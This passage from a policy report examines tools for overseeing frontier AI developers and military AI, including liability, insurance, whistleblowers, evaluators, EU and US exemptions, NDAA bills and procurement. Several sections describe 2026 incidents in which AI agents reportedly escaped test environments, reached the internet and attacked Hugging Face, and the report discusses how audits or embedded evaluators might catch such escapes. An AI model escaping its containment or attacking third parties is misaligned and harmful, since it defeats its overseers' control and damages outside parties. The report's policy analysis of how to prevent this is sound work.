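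California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which he describes as one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He argues that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law, and he calls its safety promises deceptive. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

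California is seeking $2,500 from OpenAI for each violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, though, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and change how it works. An order requiring this could do far more than the penalty to prevent another attack, but getting one may take years.

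Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.10% to 0.05%. It prevents an expected loss of $500 million, so society should want the company to take it. But if the company is worth $100 billion, the most it can lose is $100 billion, and the precaution saves it only $50 million in expected damages. A company that cared only about money would skip it. (These numbers are invented.)

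Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of cover for each site and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more, which makes about $16 billion available. Each operator can therefore lose money when another is careless, so it has a reason to press the others to improve. A pool for AI developers could work similarly, and the insurer could inspect a company's test environments before setting the premium.

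SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act do not require developers to carry such insurance. Insurers also have little data for setting premiums, because AI has not yet caused the kind of disaster the insurance would cover. If insurers have to guess, they might charge a company less for having good paperwork, even if its security is poor.

### Whistleblower protection

Employees often know about a problem months before an auditor does, and they can report it at any time. Protecting employees who report problems costs a government almost nothing, and the employees take most of the risk.

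A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how this can interfere with other kinds of oversight. The company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to tell evaluators anything awkward.

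SB 53 would probably not help private evaluators much, because its protections cover employees who work on serious safety risks. Those employees are protected when they report a substantial danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Extending the protections to private evaluators, or at least to those the state has designated, would be a small change that made embedded evaluation considerably more useful. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

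Whistleblowers can only report problems that someone at the company has noticed, so they cannot report that its agents have escaped if nobody there realises it.

### An international agency

A country's laws generally apply only within its borders, so some people want an international body to inspect AI developers in every country. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is funded by its member states and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power plants to weapons. Its inspectors count and measure the material that a country has declared. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it cannot stop a weapons programme itself. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

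No comparable agency for AI existed in December 2026. Inspectors could start with the large data centres needed for training, but a flaw in a test environment is not visible from outside, so they would also need access to a company's records and staff. Governments that regard their leading AI companies as a military asset will be reluctant to allow that. An agency would also have to include the United States and China to be of much use, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly those two governments accept limits on their forces.

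A more modest agency could be useful sooner. Without any right to enter laboratories, it could pass on incident reports and set common audit standards, so that a developer would not need a separate audit for every country.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What the overseer sees, and when | What the overseer can stop | Who pays | How it tends to fail | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
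| Disclosure and incident reports | The company's own account, at release or after an incident | Nothing directly | Company | The company misses or leaves out the problem | SB 53 and EU rules in force; RAISE Act from January 2027 |
| Independent audit | Records and controls, at intervals | Nothing directly | Usually the company | The auditor wants to keep the client | Voluntary in California and under the White House Accord; Illinois from 2028 |
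| Embedded evaluator | Internal models, data and some staff, during development | Nothing, but can publish | Company or the evaluator's funders | Narrow access and redactions | Pilots at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Licence | Whatever the regulator demands, before training or release | Training or release | Applicants, through fees | Long delays or poor tests | None in the US or EU; the EU can order a model's withdrawal |
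| Liability and insurance | Documents a court or insurer demands, mostly after harm | Practices that a court forbids | Company and insurer | The harm exceeds what the company can pay | California's suit against OpenAI; no required insurance |
| Whistleblower protection | What employees know, at any time | Nothing directly | Employees take most of the risk | Fear, or a report to someone the law doesn't list | SB 53 and EU rules |
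| International agency | Declared sites and records, under a treaty | Nothing without its members | Member states | Powerful states stay out or expel inspectors | None |

### What would have caught the incidents of summer 2026

Preventing the escapes and discovering them require different instruments. Prevention required someone to find the holes in the test environments before the agents did. A licence condition on isolation could have forced that check, and so could an audit that included a breakout attempt. An audit that only compared documents with the company's safety framework would probably have found nothing, unless the framework included a specific commitment on isolation.

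Embedded evaluators had a better chance of discovering a problem early. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had been escaping before they attacked Hugging Face. If that is true, an evaluator reading the logs every week might have recognised the escapes, but somebody would also have needed the power to pause the tests. No scheme in force by December 2026 clearly offered both close access to the logs and that power. OpenAI's assessors have some of that access but cannot pause tests, while the European Commission has the power to do so but lacks close access to the logs.

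An employee might have helped by reporting the earlier signs, if they understood them and trusted the state to act. Incident reporting could have alerted other developers afterwards. The lawsuit came four months later.

More outside testing also creates more places where something can go wrong. OpenAI has disclosed separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet during tests run by outside evaluators. In one of them, the UK's AI Security Institute had allowed internet access so that the agents could find their own tools. Any rule on isolating dangerous tests should therefore apply to outside evaluators too. The incidents are not a strong argument against using these evaluators, because they test models under conditions that the developer might avoid.

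### Objections to regulating developers

Regulators and auditors can become too sympathetic to the companies they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. Resident inspectors do not remove this danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which had resident inspectors, found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the commission let it run until February. The commission's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the owner had influenced the decision.

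AI evaluators are less independent than those inspectors because the companies choose them. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Large developers may also support rules that only they can afford to follow. OpenAI backed both California laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

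A public body can reduce regulatory capture by assigning the evaluators, paying them from a common fund and publishing their reports, as in Gujarat. This is better than having no regulator, which would leave the companies to judge themselves. Some capture will remain, particularly where a government wants a company's products for its own armed forces.

The cost to small firms depends mostly on where a law sets its threshold. A $2 million audit (an invented figure) would take 0.4% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $500 million, but 20% if it is $10 million. SB 53 therefore puts most of its duties on larger companies, so a small company with a dangerous model may escape those duties. When Newsom vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024, he objected that it applied strict standards based on model size without sufficiently considering whether systems were used in high-risk settings, according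 to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Different rules in different places are a more serious burden. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because they could add to this fragmentation. The objection has some merit, since an incident that a developer must report to New York within 72 hours may not be due in California for 15 days. SB 813 is meant to limit the problem by requiring the state to accept audits that meet substantially similar requirements. A single national law would reduce fragmentation more, but it would be better only if it were at least as strict as the state laws it replaced. Otherwise companies could use the argument for uniformity to get rid of the rules.

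Developers also worry that evaluators could reveal their secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that in early October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, partly because evaluators might take technical knowledge to a rival. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports.

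Publishing every detail of how a model gets around its controls could help criminals. But the information a company most wants to hide can be what readers need to judge the risk. A public authority could reduce this conflict by reading the complete report and deciding whether each redaction is justified, while everyone else reads the redacted version. METR used a simpler method in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models. METR stated publicly that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

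There may be too few evaluators to do all this. Apollo has six people at OpenAI to investigate one subject. Four teams of that size at each of five developers would require 120 evaluators, and CNBC describes the existing groups as a handful of small organisations. Rules on independence make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a developer. Reuters reports that the companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

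The shortage of evaluators is a reason to start with the few largest developers and the most dangerous tests. It is a weaker reason to delay oversight, because organisations will not train evaluators for jobs that do not exist. Steady funding, such as from a fee on the largest developers, would probably attract more people than another voluntary pledge.

For governments thinking about military power, the most important objection to oversight is that it could help rival countries. If American developers had to wait six months for each licence and Chinese developers did not, the Chinese armed forces might get better models first. This objection is strong against long delays, but weak against an incident report that takes a few days to write or an evaluator who works beside the engineers during a training run. The EU's rules also apply to foreign companies that sell their models there, so regulation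 does not always favour a foreign rival.

Weak security at an AI company is also a military risk. If an AI agent can escape a test environment, a foreign intelligence service may be able to break in and steal the model, giving a rival state the benefit of the research for almost nothing. A government that wants to stay ahead should therefore want someone outside the company to check that test environments are isolated, even if it rejects licences.

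## Military exemptions and oversight of defence contracts

Laws that regulate AI developers apply while a company trains a model, even if a military later buys it. They mostly stop applying once the military adapts the model and starts using it. The military then supervises itself, unless a legislature, an auditor or an export authority has a right to inspect.

### What the European Union leaves out

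Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether or not the system has been modified, and whether a ministry or a private contractor runs it.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same model to hospitals and to an army, it keeps its duties as the developer of a general-purpose model, and only the army's system falls outside the Act. The law is less clear if a company trains a model only for armies. The exclusion refers to AI systems, while the duties on training apply to models, so a lawyer could argue that those duties still apply, though in practice the European Commission might never learn that the model existed.

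*Recital 24* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. The first claim is correct, but the second is only partly convincing, because international humanitarian law restricts attacks without giving anyone outside the state a right to inspect the software behind them.

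*The AI Act National Security Exception*, a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate from public security, which it covers. If soldiers guarded railway stations after a terrorist attack and used software to pick out suspicious passengers, a government could classify this as either. The post adds that the exclusion contravenes earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied to telecom companies when governments ordered them to hand over data for national security. A similar ruling on the AI Act could bring some private contractors back under it.

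### What the American state laws leave out

California's SB 53 has a narrower exclusion, which leaves lawful activity by the federal government out of the law's definition of "catastrophic risk". According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

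This exemption removes a subject from the developer's risk assessment, but the developer must still comply with the law. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) explains that SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold. A company therefore has these duties before it has any customers and keeps them after it signs a contract with the Pentagon.

The strike on the school in Minab killed about three times as many people as the law's threshold. Even if a model had suggested the target, which nobody has shown, a lawful strike would fall outside the law's definition. If the strike was unlawful, California would have to prove that against the federal government. The definition also covers only particular scenarios, such as a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and a model listing targets for officers to approve probably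 isn't one of them.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also place their duties on developers, so a later military sale should not end those duties unless the law specifically exempts it. But states cannot regulate how the federal government fights, and federal secrecy law would override any state duty to publish classified information. SB 53 partly avoids this conflict by letting developers redact published documents to protect national security.

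### One model, from training to target list

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose model and sells it to the Pentagon. A team of 40 people copies it to a classified network and trains it further on old intelligence files to rank possible targets. Officers approve each strike. Such a use is realistic. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer about xAI's model, Grok. The official said that Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours.

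| Stage | Main rules | Who outside the armed forces looks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | SB 53, and EU rules if the company also sells the model in Europe | State and EU officials, auditors and any embedded evaluators |
| Sale | Procurement law and the contract | The company, and Congress if it asks |
| Adaptation | The Pentagon's own AI policies | Almost nobody |
| Use | IHL, rules of engagement and targeting doctrine | Nobody routinely |

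Examiners at the training stage look for dangers such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping from a test environment. They have no reason to test whether it can tell a school from a barracks, because nobody has yet given it that task.

When a company sells a model to the military, the contract can replace the company's published usage policy. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that SB 53 requires a public transparency report when a developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified version. A company that builds a special government version probably has to publish such a report, with redactions. If the Pentagon does the extra training itself, the company probably doesn't have to publish a second report, because it has deployed nothing new.

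Adaptation may change the model's behaviour more than any other step in this chain, yet it gets the least attention. The model could learn the mistakes in the old files, or learn to rank confidently when the evidence is weak. The developer's general test scores would not show either problem. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Only testing that system on that task in snow could have revealed the drop.

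Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess its AI models, but the order may not cover a tool used by a small team. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard assessment framework by June 2027 and completed assessments by January 2028. The mandatory assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year and exclude those still in research or testing. A tool for a team of 40 is therefore exempt unless the Pentagon counts it as part of Maven. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

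International humanitarian law applies in full once officers start using a target list produced by an AI tool. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons most likely doesn't cover a tool that only makes recommendations, and the company that supplies it can't see users' prompts on a classified network. Grok's role in Iran became public through a declaration in a lawsuit against xAI. Voters should have a more reliable way to learn how their armed forces choose targets.

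The same gap would exist if the buyer were a European defence ministry. The AI Act would cover the company's training of the model, and the Act's military exclusion would apply once the ministry used the model only for targeting. British defence rules do cover decision-support software, but the Ministry of Defence's own officials apply them.

### What Congress did in 2026

The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets policy for the US armed forces, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The notice must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. It must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected length. Basumallik and colleagues would also require a new notice when a waiver runs longer than expected, since an open-ended waiver could otherwise escape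 attention for years.

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI, which Just Security compares.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| RAIDA Act | Coons and Reed | Testing and certification, with exemptions to which Congress may object |
| HALO Act | Schiff | A commander who answers for each engagement or class of engagements, and tests with a realistic civilian presence |
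| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans on AI launching nuclear weapons, on some domestic surveillance and on lethal force without human judgment |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Audit records for high-consequence uses |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Operators who understand the situation, and records of targeting decisions |
| WARP Act | Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects soldiers' skills and judgment |

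Slotkin's bill sets the clearest test for a waiver. The defense secretary could waive the ban on lethal force without human judgment only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the system made no more errors than trained people doing similar work. A system with Maven's early scores would have fallen far short of that standard. Other terms are much looser. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgement" a loophole, because the bill doesn't define "appropriate".

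The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this into its draft NDAA for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text mostly follows the Coons and Reed bill but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, so it would apply to the team of 40. Commanders would have to be able to supervise and stop the system. The system would have to record the data and logic behind each target, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons could not be waived.

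A repository of failures might still miss the most important kind of error. If a database lists a school as a barracks and the model ranks it as one, the software has worked as intended, so the Pentagon could decide there is nothing to report. Just Security found that none of the Senate bills systematically requires the armed forces to assess civilian harm before deploying an AI system, or deals with reviews after a strike. The bills also don't say how much time a person needs to check a recommendation.

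The House version is less detailed but includes one very useful provision, which would make the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. That would close the gap for decision-support systems, although the Pentagon would write most of the new rules itself. The House bill would also create a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

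Neither version had become law by mid-November. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, partly because of the war with Iran, and the House passed its bill on 22 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) says that committee staff were negotiating a compromise and that both bills will expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then start again. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the Senate framework, is in line to chair the Senate committee, and a new bill would therefore probably keep much of the text.

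### Budgets

Control over funding is often more effective than a reporting requirement. The Senate draft tasks the Pentagon's operational testing office with checking that AI systems work against adaptive enemies. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, a year after Hegseth halved its staff. Congress could do more for testing by rejecting the cut than by adding more test criteria.

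Legislators also have smaller tools. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate draft restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, wants to revive an oversight subcommittee and examine contracts with private companies. This may become harder because, as the newsletter Banner and Backbone reports in *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, an executive order from November requires companies with federal contracts to inform the White House of any questions from Congress about their work. If this is accurate, an AI company might hesitate to answer a committee frankly.

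Germany's parliament has a more direct power over purchases. Under a long-standing rule, the defence ministry must bring contracts worth more than €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee before signing them. Members can therefore ask what a drone's software does before approving the purchase, instead of reading a report a year later. But the rule depends on price, and a dangerous adaptation may be cheap. A ministry could pay a contractor €3 million to retrain a model for targeting without reaching the threshold. The American cut-off at 500 users has the same weakness.

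### Inspectors, auditors and testing institutes

An inspector general is an internal watchdog with legal power to demand records. Such an office can examine military AI, as the Pentagon's did in 2022 when it published an evaluation of how officials managed the Maven contracts. But that evaluation covered contract management, and a well-managed contract can still deliver software that mistakes trucks for tanks. The office's independence is also limited. The defense secretary can stop an audit that involves operational plans, but must notify Congress. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025.

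The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, and some of its auditors have security clearances. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. Such auditors are good at noticing when a policy is missing or not followed. They would need engineers and a copy of the adapted model to find out whether the model's rankings are any good.

The UK government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have engineers who test commercial models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Either institute could in principle send security-cleared staff to a classified network with test cases that the team adapting the model for military use has never seen, including past targets that turned out to be schools. It would need a legal right to do so, because a ministry in a hurry to deploy software has little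 reason to invite it. It would also have to report to someone other than the minister who wants the software.

### Purchase terms and export licences

A purchase contract can cover the adaptation stage, which most laws do not. The armed force can require a fixed version of the model, test results for the adapted version and access for cleared auditors. Wei and Shu recommend that the state's own software record which model version produced each output, the input it received, when a person intervened and what happened afterwards. They want these logs so that the state doesn't depend on its supplier's account, but an outside auditor could also use them.

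Recent American policy uses contracts mainly to protect the government from its vendors. In June 2026 President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 replaced one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as putting speed of adoption ahead of cautious governance. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes the earlier guidance as including evaluations by an "independent reviewing authority", though agencies had wide discretion to waive its safeguards. Under the new memorandum, contracts or other means must ensure that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a system in the field without federal knowledge and approval, according to a summary by the vendor Carahsoft. This requirement is reasonable, and it also helps auditors, who need to know that the model they examine is the one in use. But it means that a company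 that discovers a dangerous fault must wait for permission to fix it.

A weakness of procurement terms as oversight is that the buyer writes them. If the Pentagon no longer wants independent tests, it can leave them out of the next contract.

Export licences let a government control what its companies sell to foreign armies. Just Security reports that in June 2026 the US government used existing export rules to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic responded by withdrawing them from everyone. The government can therefore use export rules to restrict AI, but they are a blunt tool. For conventional arms, US officials weigh what a particular buyer is likely to do with the product, but the United States doesn't appear to have similar transfer standards for military AI.

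A better export licence for target-ranking software might require tests on local buildings and vehicles, and officials could refuse buyers with a record of attacking civilians. Just Security suggests the debate about spyware exports as a model. Officials have to apply these controls before delivery, because a foreign army that has the software on its own network can keep using it after the licence ends. Export licences also don't restrict the exporting country's own use of the same software.

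### The government as regulator and customer

A government that both supervises a company and buys from it has interests that can conflict. It may be lenient because withdrawing a faulty model would deprive its own planners of a tool. It may also use its power as a regulator to get better terms as a customer, or its power as a customer to get what it wants as a regulator. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says that NSPM-11 directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer could reasonably wonder whether publishing an embarrassing finding about a military system would count as such conduct.

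The best reply is that the Pentagon, as the customer, has a stronger reason than any outside regulator to test the software it buys, because soldiers will die if, for example, their air-defence software fails. This is persuasive for faults that endanger the buyer's own troops, but much less so for faults that endanger foreign civilians, who cannot vote in US elections and are not party to the contract.

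American nuclear regulation had the same conflict. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave civilian safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An equivalent step for AI would separate the supervision of AI developers from the departments that buy military models.

California is already fairly independent in this respect, since it doesn't buy targeting software. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the fiscal 2027 defence bill could include another attempt to override state AI laws, after Congress dropped one from the previous year's bill. If the attempt succeeded and no strict federal rules replaced the state laws, the federal government would be the only American government left to supervise AI companies, while also being their largest military customer.

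### Secrecy and speed

Armed forces have good reasons not to publish how their AI works. If an enemy learned that a system's accuracy halves in snow, it would move its tanks when it snowed. An enemy that knew which features raise a building's rank on a target list could disguise its headquarters as a hospital or make a real hospital look like a military target.

These are stronger reasons to keep information from the public than from an outside examiner with a security clearance. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that examines safety at nuclear weapons sites. Its staff work with classified information, and it makes recommendations to the energy secretary, who must say whether the department accepts them. The board can't order a site to close, so a similar one for military AI would have limited power. But it would let someone outside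 the Pentagon read the test results and tell Congress if they were bad.

The harder objection is that oversight takes time. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, says that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true for some decisions. If an enemy changes its jamming overnight, a drone unit can't wait three months for an institute to test a software update, and the delay could kill more people than a fault in the update would. But the claim is much too broad as a general rule, because it applies equally to a jamming filter and to a model that ranks buildings on a target list.

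Auditors could make many checks after an operation, without slowing it. Suppose officers approve 2,000 targets ranked by a model, and 40 of them (2%) are based on badly outdated files. An auditor who checked 150 of the 2,000 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 40, and would find three on average. A small team with security clearance could do this within weeks and warn commanders before the next campaign, or during a long one. The audit couldn't save anyone in the first 96 hours. To prevent those early deaths, somebody has to test the adapted model before the war starts, when the objection that checks slow operations is weakest.
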